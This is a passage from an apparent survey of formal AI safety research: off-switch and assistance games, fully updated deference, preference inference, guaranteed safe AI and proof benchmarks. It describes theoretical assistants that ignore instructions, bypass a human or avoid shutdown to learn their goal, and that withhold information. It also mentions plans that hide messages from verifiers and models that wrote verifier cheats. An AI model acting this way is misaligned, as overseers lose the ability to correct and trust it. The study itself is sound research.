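In a one-round game, the assistant would accept this. With 99 rounds left, it does better to ignore the instruction, do nothing for the rest of the round and propose b in the next one. If the human approves, it can earn up to 99. The assistant disobeys a perfectly rational human even though its prior is correct and it is unsure about the payoffs. Theorem 1 therefore does not extend to repeated games in this form.

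The guarantee fails because the human can only answer "go ahead" or "switch off". A rational human rejects action a because it is bad, so the assistant learns nothing about action b from the refusal. Adding a third reply, "wait", restores the guarantee, at least for a rational human. "Wait" means that the assistant should stay on but not carry out a. A human who knows that b is worthwhile will say "wait", so the assistant can now infer from "switch off" that it has nothing useful to do and no reason to stay on.

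Long plans are harder to judge rationally. If a person judges each step correctly 95 percent of the time and has to get all ten steps right, the error rate for the whole plan is 40 percent, just above the 39 percent at which the assistant stops deferring in the worked example. The assistant could ask about each step separately, which keeps the error rate at 5 percent per step but requires ten questions instead of one.

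Questions take up people's time. If asking lowers the payoff by c, waiting for a human who never errs yields 2.8 − c, so the assistant asks only if c is below 1.8. With a human who errs 10 percent of the time, the limit drops to 1.34. An assistant that is 99 percent sure of a good outcome asks a human who never errs only if c is below 0.06.

Users may want a robot that asks permission only for some actions, since few people would keep a household robot that asked before picking up each mug. When the robot acts without asking, nobody has a chance to stop it first, so it doesn't defer in the theorem's sense, though it may still stop when told to. It asks about the right actions only if its uncertainty is well calibrated.

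### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded in 2016 that their model has only one source of information about U, the human's use of the switch. If there were other sources, the assistant might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection to using uncertainty as a safety mechanism.

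In its example, an assistant considers three goals equally likely to be the right one. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers reaching for the off-switch, and concludes that the right goal must be one of the other two. The argument is easier to follow with some illustrative numbers:

| Option | Expected value to the assistant |
|---|---|
| Pursue a compromise between the two remaining goals | 5 |
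| Shut down and let people pursue the right goal themselves | 6 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right, then pursue it | 10 |

The assistant shuts down willingly when it lacks the last option, even though people are less capable than it is, but it resists when it has that option. It resists even before it has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will learn.

Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve does not help. If people's behavior depends on which goal is right, the assistant can learn the goal by watching them. If their behavior doesn't depend on that, the assistant has no reason to think that people would do better without it.

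The objection matters only if the assistant ends up with the wrong goal. If the prior includes people's true preferences and the assistant learns them, the option worth 10 is also the best one for people. If the prior leaves them out, the assistant can learn everything available and still be wrong, like Carey's faulty assistant. It then has no uncertainty left to make it listen to people who object.

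The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange on this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that an assistant could become certain of a very bad goal only if its prior gave every better goal a probability of zero, which designers should never let happen. He added that a slightly wrong goal that gave people 99.9 percent of what they could have had would probably still leave them far better off than their own efforts would. He also argued that staying on to observe is itself an action, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the theorem implies that the assistant should propose it and let the human refuse.

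Yudkowsky answered that an assistant stops learning once more information is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to state would by then have settled on something far from human values. Even a perfect rule would only make correction unnecessary and would not make the assistant accept it.

Astral Codex Ten says the crux is whether the assistant could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. The off-switch theorem cannot settle this, because it takes the prior as given. Russell's argument about staying on to observe is valid, but it gives little protection against a bad prior. The incentive to ask shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident, and at 99 percent confidence a small chance of human error is enough to remove it. Russell's 99.9 percent figure is an illustration,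 and no theorem shows that a prior anyone can write down would come that close.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, proved that an assistant of this kind shuts down whenever it should if four conditions hold. The assistant must have learned the human's values from what it has observed, be able to shut itself down reliably, and know everything else the human bases the decision on, and the human must never ask for an unneeded shutdown. They say that conditions like these hold only in restricted circumstances. Even when the conditions hold, the assistant shuts down because it has worked out that it should, and it might not do so merely because someone told it to.

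*The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that the off-switch argument works for an assistant with well-founded uncertainty and a correct model of people, but conjectures that AI agents treat their goals as settled by default.

### Which assumptions have a threshold

Two of the relaxations come with a number in the worked example, and the others do not:

| Assumption | What happens to deference without it |
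|---|---|
| The human never errs | Kept up to an error rate of 39% |
| Asking is free | Kept up to a cost of 1.8 per question |
| There is only one round | Lost if the human can only say "go ahead" or "switch off", kept if "wait" is possible |
| The prior is correct | Lost in some cases, with no general measure of how wrong it may be |
| The switch is the only source of information | Lost if the assistant can learn more by staying on |
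| The assistant updates perfectly | Lost in some situations, however small the chance of error |

The 39 percent figure is less useful to a designer than a stability margin is to a control engineer, because counting a person's mistakes requires knowing what that person wanted, which is what the assistant is supposed to find out. The assistant also acts on its own estimate of the error rate, so if its estimate is 45 percent when the true rate is 5 percent, it will not wait, and the human will get 1.0 instead of 2.57.

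## Assistance games with limited information and imperfect people, 2018 to 2026

The original off-switch theorem assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. In practice, an assistant often knows things its user doesn't, and more capable assistants will know more of them. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), Garber, Subramani and colleagues gave each side some private information and found that the best assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human.

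### The File Deletion Game

A user wants to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The assistant writes either legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0. The two kinds are also equally likely, and only the assistant knows which it has written. Not running the code yields 0. Running it yields:

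| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so the user allows it. This policy yields 1 on average.

The assistant does better by running legacy code immediately and waiting for the user only when the code is modern. Legacy code then yields an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. With modern code, the user refuses on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, for an average of (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The overall average is 7/4. Bypassing the user lowers the payoff when legacy code runs on version 2.0, but it lets the user infer that the code is modern whenever the assistant waits.

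Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't know, even if the human doesn't know everything. The same holds if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed. In this game, the assistant needs only one word to tell the user the type of code. The user then allows only matching code, and always deferring yields (3 + 5)/4 = 2. This second guarantee depends on full communication, which may be impossible when an assistant has observed far more than a person can take in. When communication is only partial, a larger set of possible messages can make the best assistant defer less in some games.

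Informing the human more can also reduce deference. In a second version of the game, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability, and the code is of type A or B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version, the AI's best policy is always to wait. The user then allows the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the user sees the full version number, always waiting yields about 1.17, but running type A code at once and waiting only with type B yields 1.33. The better-informed user can identify the one very bad case, version 1.0 with type B, but only if waiting reveals that the code is type B.

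In both games the human is better off, as measured by the game's payoffs, when the assistant bypasses them. Garber and colleagues also show that better information never lowers the best payoff the two can reach together. So the assistant is still beneficial in Russell's sense, but it is no longer guaranteed to defer. They warn that real payoff functions may leave out things people care about, so an assistant that avoids shutdown to raise the payoff could still do harm.

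### Reasons to withhold information

An assistant can also influence a decision by controlling what the human sees. In simple cases, an assistant that shares the human's goals reveals as much as possible. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and running an experiment afterwards yields +1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the human should skip the experiment and get 0. If the assistant turns on logging, the human runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the assistant turns it on even though the log may reveal a failure.

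In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) found three reasons for an optimal assistant to withhold information that it could provide without giving up anything else.

The first is to pass on private knowledge. A user wants to install one of ten versions of a program and sees a list of those available. Only the assistant knows which ones work with the user's other software. If it can't send a message, its best move is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. It doesn't need to do this if it can tell the user everything it knows.

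A second reason is to find out what the human wants. Suppose a user must choose between two computers that differ only in the brand of processor, and the assistant needs to know whether the user prefers machines with graphics chips. The assistant can make one computer look as if it has a graphics chip and watch which one the user picks. This helps only if the user picks the machine that looks better and doesn't use the choice to send a signal. If the user and the assistant can communicate in both directions, the assistant no longer has this reason either.

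The third reason remains even when neither side has private information, so communication doesn't remove it. It arises because people make more mistakes when options are close in value. A user has to choose between two settings. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so the user expects it to be worth 4. If the user picks the better of two options with probability 1/(1 + exp(−difference)), the results are:

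| | Chance of choosing correctly | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, better setting worth 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, better setting worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

The manual yields 3.86 on average, slightly less than the summary, so the assistant withholds the manual. In this example, the incentive to withhold it appears only when the user is more rational than a certain threshold and disappears if the user is perfectly rational, so making the user more rational does not steadily reduce the incentive.

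Emmons and colleagues call this behavior interference rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. They also proved that there is always an optimal solution without interference if one judges the assistant's whole policy instead of its separate actions. A user can learn more from a list they know the assistant has filtered than from a complete one. But real users rarely know an assistant's policy, and helpful filtering may look the same as manipulation from the outside.

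### Preferences and irrationality

The third reason for withholding information depends on a model of human error, as does any attempt to learn preferences from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an assistant could learn without such a model. They described a person as a set of preferences and a planner, which turns those preferences into actions and includes all the person's biases.

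Suppose Sam eats cake every afternoon. At least four explanations fit:

| Sam's preferences | Sam's planner | What a helpful assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Wants cake | Picks the best option | Buys cake |
| Wants to avoid cake | Always picks the worst option | Hides the cake |
| Has no preference | Eats cake out of habit | Nothing |
| Wants to lose weight | Plans well but gives in at four o'clock | Helps Sam resist |

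Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any preferences can explain any behavior, given a suitable planner (a way of turning preferences into actions). More observation cannot identify the true preferences, because the result holds even for an assistant that already predicts every action perfectly. Asking Sam doesn't identify them either, since an answer is also behavior, and a planner that reverses Sam's preferences when choosing actions would also reverse them when choosing an answer.

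Choosing the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, as scientists often do, favors the wrong explanations here. The first three rows need little beyond a description of what Sam does, while the fourth must also specify when Sam gives in and how strongly. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. If the fourth explanation takes 100 bits more than the first, the prior makes it about 10³⁰ times less likely. The prior also barely favors a sensible explanation over its exact reverse, which needs only two extra minus signs.

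Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the simple, useless explanations of a person's behavior are close to the shortest possible. They only conjectured that the sensible ones are much longer, citing the many biases psychologists have found and people's disagreements about what is rational. Whether or not the conjecture is true, the designer has to supply some assumptions about how people's choices relate to what they want, and behavior alone cannot confirm those assumptions. People can judge each other's motives because they share such assumptions.

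Without any assumption about human rationality, the guarantee is therefore lost. With one, its survival depends on how wrong the assumption may be.

### How much error the inference tolerates

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied this question in 2023 and 2024 for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a payoff function from behavior. One harmless error is misjudging how noisy a person's choices are. Suppose a person picks tea over coffee 73 percent of the time, and the assistant assumes the person is half as noisy as they are. It then underestimates every difference in value by a factor of two, but it still correctly ranks the options and gambles between them.

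Other small errors do much more damage. Suppose someone takes $1,000 today over $1,008 next month because a month's delay makes money worth 1 percent less to them. An assistant that assumes the delay makes it worth only half a percent less will calculate that the later payment is worth about $1,003 to them today. It then has to explain the choice by some other preference, such as a dislike of whoever is paying, and may act on that invented preference elsewhere.

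Skalse and Abate measured the error on a scale from 0, for equivalent preferences, to 1, for opposite ones. Under the usual models of behavior, any mistake, however small, about how strongly people discount the future can lead to an error of at least 0.5 in all but trivial environments. The same holds for mistakes about how people's actions affect the world.

They also proved that very different preferences can produce almost identical behavior. This includes cases where little is at stake. For example, a person who picks tea 50.1 percent of the time and one who picks it 49.9 percent of the time have opposite preferences, but neither may care much about the choice. The discounting result is more serious because it can involve strong preferences.

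The theorems therefore cover particular errors in an assistant's model of people, such as assuming the wrong amount of noise in their choices, but they don't establish how wrong the model can be in general before the assistant becomes unsafe.

### More than one person

The original game has one human, who shares the assistant's payoff. If the assistant instead maximizes the sum of several people's payoffs, the person holding the switch may have a different goal. Suppose an action is worth +5 to Ann and either +1 or −3 to Ben, with equal probability, and Ben holds the switch. Acting yields an average total of 5 − 1 = 4. If the assistant waits, a selfish Ben allows the action only when it is worth +1 to him, so the total is 6 half the time and 0 otherwise, or 3 on average. The assistant therefore bypasses Ben, even though he is perfectly rational and it is unsure what he wants.

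Learning what several people want is also harder because they may have reasons to mislead the assistant. Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues introduced multi-principal assistance games in 2020 and connected them to Allan Gibbard's 1973 voting theorem. Gibbard proved that if a deterministic voting procedure allows three or more outcomes and gives no single person control, somebody gains by voting tactically in some situations. An assistant that infers preferences from behavior and acts on them is such a procedure, with people's behavior as their votes.

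For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Carl each work on a shared house, and the assistant then joins the most popular job, or repairs the roof if there is a tie. Ben works in the kitchen and Carl on the roof. Ann values an hour's work at 3 in the garden, 2 in the kitchen and 0 on the roof. If she works in the garden, the three jobs tie and the assistant repairs the roof. If she works in the kitchen, the assistant joins her there, so she may pretend to prefer the kitchen.

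If Ann pretends, she loses 1 unit of payoff for every hour she works and gains 2 for every hour the assistant works. If she works 10 hours and the assistant works 4, honesty yields 30 and pretending yields 28. If the assistant works 6 hours, pretending yields 32. Fickinger and colleagues proved more generally that if people earn a large enough share of the total payoff through their own work, each does best by working honestly, whatever the others do.

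This theorem avoids Gibbard's result because misleading the assistant carries a penalty, whereas casting a dishonest ballot carries none in itself. But it covers only cases where people do much of the work, which will become less common as assistants take over more of it. It also leaves open whether adding up payoffs is a fair way to settle disagreements.

### Preferences that change

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved a guarantee for an assistant that works with one person over many rounds, even if the person's preferences differ in every round. The proof requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round, so the assistant can't influence them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also showed fundamental limits on what any assistant can learn if the preferences can depend on what happened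 in earlier rounds.

Assistants that people use every day probably influence what their users want. Suppose a woman enjoys walking, which is worth 5 a day to her, and doesn't care for gambling. An assistant could spend a month getting her interested in slot machines, after which gambling would be worth 10 a day to her. This would be a loss by her present preferences but a gain by her later ones. An assistant that maximizes her total satisfaction over the year, measuring each day by the preferences she has that day, would get her interested in gambling.

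In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an assistant should maximize when it can influence a person's preferences. One definition uses only the person's present preferences, which would hold people to preferences they have outgrown. Another requires that present and later preferences both approve. This would protect people from changes they now object to, but it would also stop an assistant from encouraging a reluctant child to take up music. Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious, and they concluded that there may be no straightforward solution. There is no agreed statement of what a safety proof should guarantee when an assistant can influence preferences.

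### Preferences that are incomplete

People sometimes cannot rank two options. Suppose a man cannot compare a well-paid job in the city with a worse-paid one near his sick mother. If a questionnaire requires an answer, he may pick one job today and the other tomorrow. An assistant that assumes a single scale of value will conclude that he values the jobs equally. If he did, a small pay rise for one job should settle his choice, but he still wavers when offered one.

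Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved that a person forced to choose in this way looks irrational to the assistant. In the off-switch example of the previous section, the assistant stops deferring once it believes the human errs more than 39 percent of the time. If it mistakes the man's reversals for errors, it may estimate a rate close to 50 percent and choose the job for him, though this is the kind of decision people would want to make themselves.

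Benavoli and colleagues suggest letting people answer that they cannot choose. The assistant then learns several scales of value, such as money and family, and considers one option better only if no scale ranks it lower. In the example, it would learn that a higher salary makes the city job better than before, but still not better than the other job. This keeps the assistant from treating choices between incomparable options as mistakes. However, it cannot rank the options in some decisions and must leave those decisions to the human.

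An assistant must still be uncertain about a user's preferences in order to defer. In a separate test with complete preferences, Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who each gave 30 noisy answers. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of a user's preferences never deferred. Assistants that also tracked their uncertainty deferred in some cases, and three approximations of the ideal calculation gave similar results.

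In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) doubts that using several scales solves the problem. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri holds that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so an assistant that must act has to apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which is impractical on a large scale. The objection is strong against an assistant that works alone but weaker against one that can ask, if such decisions are rare enough for people to handle. Nobody has measured how rare they are.

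### Limited computation

The best assistant described so far calculates perfectly. Real assistants can't do this, because a policy must specify an action for every possible history of observations. With ten possible observations per step, there are ten billion histories after ten steps. Emmons and colleagues note that solving assistance games in which both sides have limited information is NEXP-hard in general. No algorithm can solve all such games in polynomial time, even if P = NP.

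Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found a fast approximation for simpler games. In each round, the human sees their current preference and acts, the assistant responds, and both receive the same payoff. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ joint plans. The assistant's plan is a codebook with one response to each human action, and the human can pick the most useful entry each time. The more good entries the codebook has, the less value each new one adds. This property, called submodularity, makes it possible to find a good codebook without trying them all.

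The resulting guarantee is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the payoff of the best fixed joint plan, minus a loss from learning. The loss per round shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the two players agree on a code beforehand, the fourth root becomes a square root, and 100 times as many rounds are enough. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly, which few computer scientists believe.

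This theorem is weaker than the original, but it no longer requires unlimited computation. Instead, it requires the human to follow an algorithm too, recalculating a joint plan from all past preferences. The assistant's part is easier and works with many standard learning methods.

### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, gave up guarantees and trained an assistant for a much larger game. The assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change.

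PPO, a standard learning method, failed at this. Early in training, the assistant put most of its blocks in the wrong place, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions, much as a chess program does. The results with a simulated person were:

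| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses with each kind of help and rated it on a five-point scale. AssistanceZero scored 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a person removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed the other wrong blocks.

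The assistants' performance depended heavily on which model of a person they were trained with. Models that assumed nearly rational players built houses faster than real people and predicted their actions badly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. The most successful models combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. These results fit Skalse and Abate's warning about wrong models of behavior, and suggest that designers can reduce the problem with data on how people act.

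For large games, the only evidence is an experiment. It shows that an assistant can be useful while unsure of the goal, but it gives no bound on how far the assistant is from optimal. The game also has no off-switch, so the experiment does not test whether the assistant would defer to a person who wanted to stop it.

### One round of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, looked for games small or regular enough to solve exactly. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person, who moves first, wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

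Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a prior probability b, and the person puts a block at the side. An ordinary robot treats the person as someone working alone. Such a person would always start at the side for the wide shape. For the tall shape either block can come first, so the person would start at the side half the time. By Bayes' rule, the robot's new probability for the wide shape is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

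Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because the probability the robot assigns to the wide shape after one move cannot exceed it, however rational the robot assumes the person to be. If b is 0.2, the ceiling is one third. Whenever b is below one third, the ceiling is below one half, so the robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability and puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side. Either way it builds the tall shape, and a person who wants the wide one cannot prevent this.

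The solution is for each side to consider how the other will reason. Someone who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting on top, which leaves no doubt about their goal. A robot that expects this can take a block at the side as a sure sign of the wide shape. The probability it assigns to the wide shape then rises to 1 from any prior above zero, and the person can always get the shape they want.

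Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. The robot can check these conditions in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions on each side. In these cases the guarantee holds without heavy computation, but the proof requires both players to be almost perfectly rational.

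That requirement can be extreme. The calculation assumes that the person expects the ordinary robot to make occasional mistakes and prefers whichever first move makes them less likely. With a prior of 1 percent for the wide shape and one of the paper's noise levels, someone who wants the tall shape gains only about 0.017 points by starting on top, when each block is worth 1 point. For a block at the side to make the robot even 50 percent sure of the wide shape, that person would have to start on top about 99 percent of the time despite the small gain.

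The new robot can also do worse than the old one if people don't signal. Suppose b is 0.2 and people who want the tall shape start at the side half the time, as they would alone. The old robot always builds the tall shape and is wrong 20 percent of the time. The new robot takes every block at the side as a request for the wide shape and is wrong 40 percent of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot gives people more control even when its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more to what they do. A user who understands the convention can always get the right shape from the new robot but not from the old one. Their tests were calculations on the block example, so they don't show how quickly real users would learn the convention.

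## Proofs proposed for advanced AI, 2018 to 2026

The theorems on assistance games cover small games with a fixed list of goals and actions. Researchers have also looked for guarantees about AI systems that act in the wider world and may know far more than their supervisors.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest proposal, in which a powerful AI system submits its plans to a verifier. The verifier uses a world model, which describes mathematically what a plan would cause, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. It either proves that the plan meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Neither requires anyone to understand how the AI system works.

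Suppose an AI system proposes settings for a power grid. The world model describes how the load on each line depends on the settings, the weather and demand. The specification requires every line to stay below its rated load. The verifier checks the settings against every level of demand the model allows, and if the check fails, a simpler backup controller runs the grid instead.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide:

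| Component | Weak version | Strong version | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model with a proof that it follows from the laws of physics | The model includes every effect that matters to the specification |
| Specification | Plain-language rules that another AI interprets | A complete formal statement of what people want | Anything that meets the specification is safe enough |
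| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof, or a reliable limit on the probability of failure | The proof checker and its hardware work correctly |

One proposed specification is that the AI be provably beneficial in an assistance game, which would introduce the difficulties of learning preferences from behavior.

They also show how errors in the world model would affect the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 99 percent over 10 steps but only 37 percent over 1,000. The formula resembles the bounds used in robust control, but nobody knows how to measure ε for a model of how a society will react to something new.

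Because people are especially hard to model, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of possible behaviors and requiring safety for all of them. A self-driving car's model might assume that a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. After two seconds the pedestrian could be anywhere within 6 metres of where they started, so the car has to keep clear of that whole circle. The proof then doesn't depend on predicting what the pedestrian will do, but in a crowded street the car might never be able to move.

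Some critics think the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This is only partly convincing. Carrying out a plan requires accurate predictions of that plan's effects, but verification requires a model that covers every plan the AI might propose. The AI's own model might also be unreadable to people.

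Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the 17 authors, had proposed a stricter version in 2023. Engineers would build hardware from simple parts, such as sensors and memory chips, each with a proof based on physics that it meets its specification and reveals tampering. This is meant to stop attacks like rowhammer. Their near-term examples include DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips with a remote off-switch.

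### Critics and replies

Andrew Dickson objects that such proofs would cover only a simplified and uncertain model of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes one of his examples, the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that programming errors would not make its software fail, but none about the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a proof about a machine describes the machine in front of them.

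Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing Python programs, argues similarly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three components move the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He also rejects building only verified tools in place of general AI, because machine learning would outperform such tools at many tasks, and because a simple loop that keeps asking a tool what to do next turns it into an agent.

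*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that an inexact model can still be reliable. It must be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model that bounds the temperature below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a part that melts at 80 degrees will not melt. Software can also compare the model with incoming measurements and switch to a backup controller if they disagree.

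The two sides disagree most clearly about DNA. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The response proposes a much narrower check for viruses. For each protein a virus codes for, the verifier would model whether it could help the virus enter a human cell. If none could, the virus could not infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because overapproximations usually reject some safe cases. It would still need reliable predictions of how proteins interact, and sequences that are harmful in other ways would need other checks. The response acknowledges that its full plan for protection against dangerous DNA is beyond current capabilities.

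Other replies concern the AI system itself. A clever system might hide a message or a harmful side effect in a plan that passes the check. If the verifier also proves that only one plan meets the requirements, the AI can only submit that plan or decline, so it can pass on at most one bit of information. If guarantees hold only for short periods, the verifier can check just the next two steps to ensure that the backup controller could still return the system to safety afterwards.

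The response limits the proposal to areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. It does not describe the approach as promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. This restriction answers many of the objections but excludes much of what people now use AI for.

### Learning with a set of models

Standard learning theorems assume that one of the learner's candidate models is exactly true, which is an idealization in any complicated environment. In 2025 Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy relaxed this assumption by letting each candidate be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

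Suppose a commuter chooses between two train lines every morning. In an ordinary model, line A might be on time with probability 0.85, independently each day. If the delays follow a pattern the commuter cannot see, this model is false and the theorem does not apply. A set-valued model might set only a minimum probability of being on time, such as 0.8 for line A and 0.6 for line B. The actual probabilities can change every day within these limits, even in response to the commuter's earlier choices.

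Appel and Kosoy proved limits on how much a learner loses while finding out which item on its list is right. If the item in the example is on the list, and their theory shows the problem is learnable, the commuter's long-run average approaches at least 0.8. This guarantee is weaker than the usual one because it compares the learner with the best worst-case result. Even if line B were on time 95 percent of the time, a commuter who always took line A would meet the guarantee. Appel and Kosoy did not address how quickly a computer could run such a learner.

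This brings learning closer to robust control. At least one set on the list must still contain the truth, and a set wide enough to ensure that may be too wide to give a useful guarantee.

### Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to build guaranteed safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, a British government research funding agency. The programme's founding director was David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could control systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers.

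ARIA has since changed most of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the programme cancelled its work on training specialized AI systems. General models had improved so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple expected to reject every team that applied. The £18 million for this work went to software tools for modelling and proof.

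ARIA also cancelled the next phase of its work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had depended on a hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which had proved false. The original strategy therefore failed before anyone could test most of its mathematics.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and aims instead to make society more resilient. The programme is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models and proofs together. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. A funding call that closed in July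 2026 invited some teams to verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The programme ends in late 2027.

Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will mostly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. One part of the programme therefore develops ways to help people review both, for example by showing them unexpected cases that a specification allows.

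### Cheaper proofs

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI models could do such work on a much smaller scale. Each model received a formal specification and had to write a program and a proof that the program meets it. Most tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. The models usually had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

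| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

Verus was harder than Dafny partly because Verus programs use machine integers, so a proof has to rule out the kind of overflow that broke binary search. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs that were complete except for the verifier's hints, the best success rate rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent in 2025.

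These figures are already out of date. In 2026 AI agents wrote and verified the compression program lean-zip, and Claude produced a new result on lattices, along with Lean proofs. Researchers are also moving to larger problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding benchmark as its main broad test, and a second benchmark that involves filling in missing proofs in an existing code library.

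Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of solved tasks and found that about 9 percent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 percent had poor translations from the original language. In roughly a quarter of cases, then, the proof was valid but did not establish what the task's author had intended. Some models also generated cheats, such as a command that makes the verifier accept a step without proof, but the researchers' software rejected them.

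If proofs take less work, people can verify code that would otherwise stay in the trusted base, such as seL4's startup code. But a proof cannot show that the specification is what people want, that a chip behaves as its model predicts, or that a world model includes everything that matters. AI can help people find mistakes in all three, as a reviewer or tester would, but it cannot guarantee that it has found them all.

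### Five objectives in order of priority

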